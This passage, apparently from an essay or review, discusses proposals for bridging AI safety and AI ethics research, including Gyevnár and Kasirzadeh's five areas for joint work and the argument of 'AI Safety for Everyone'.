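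They are right that no measure of collaboration can show whether two goals conflict, but their examples are hypothetical too. They propose measuring how often methods that reduce hallucination also increase abilities useful for deception, and until someone does this, the size of the conflict is unknown. A conflict also wouldn't justify keeping the researchers apart. If a safeguard from one field can undermine the other's goals, researchers in both fields have more reason to read each other's work.

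Some of the 163 papers outside the disengaged mode already contain examples of interactions between safeguards. One notes that methods for reducing toxic language have made models biased against marginalised groups. Another proves that making a learning system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend studying such interactions systematically, as one of five opportunities for joint work. The other four are what evaluations can prove, how open AI models should be, risks from many AI systems interacting, and public oversight of competition between developers.

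Their proposal is narrower than Roytburg and Miller's. They want to connect the problems but leave aside the communities and their moral outlooks, which they think would take anthropological research to understand. They also accept that separation can be useful. Confrontation can expose hidden assumptions and show whose evidence counts, some disagreements reflect legitimate differences in values, and forced consensus could weaken regulation.

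*AI Safety for Everyone* argues, from the safety side, that equating safety with existential risk discourages researchers who care about safe systems but doubt the predictions of catastrophe. It also argues that the usual contrast between present and future harms oversimplifies the literature. Adversarial robustness, for example, matters for systems in use now and for more powerful ones later, so people who work on such problems have good reason to share results. The argument is less persuasive for agent foundations or workplace surveillance, where researchers in the other field would have little to contribute and a lack of contact does neither side much harm.
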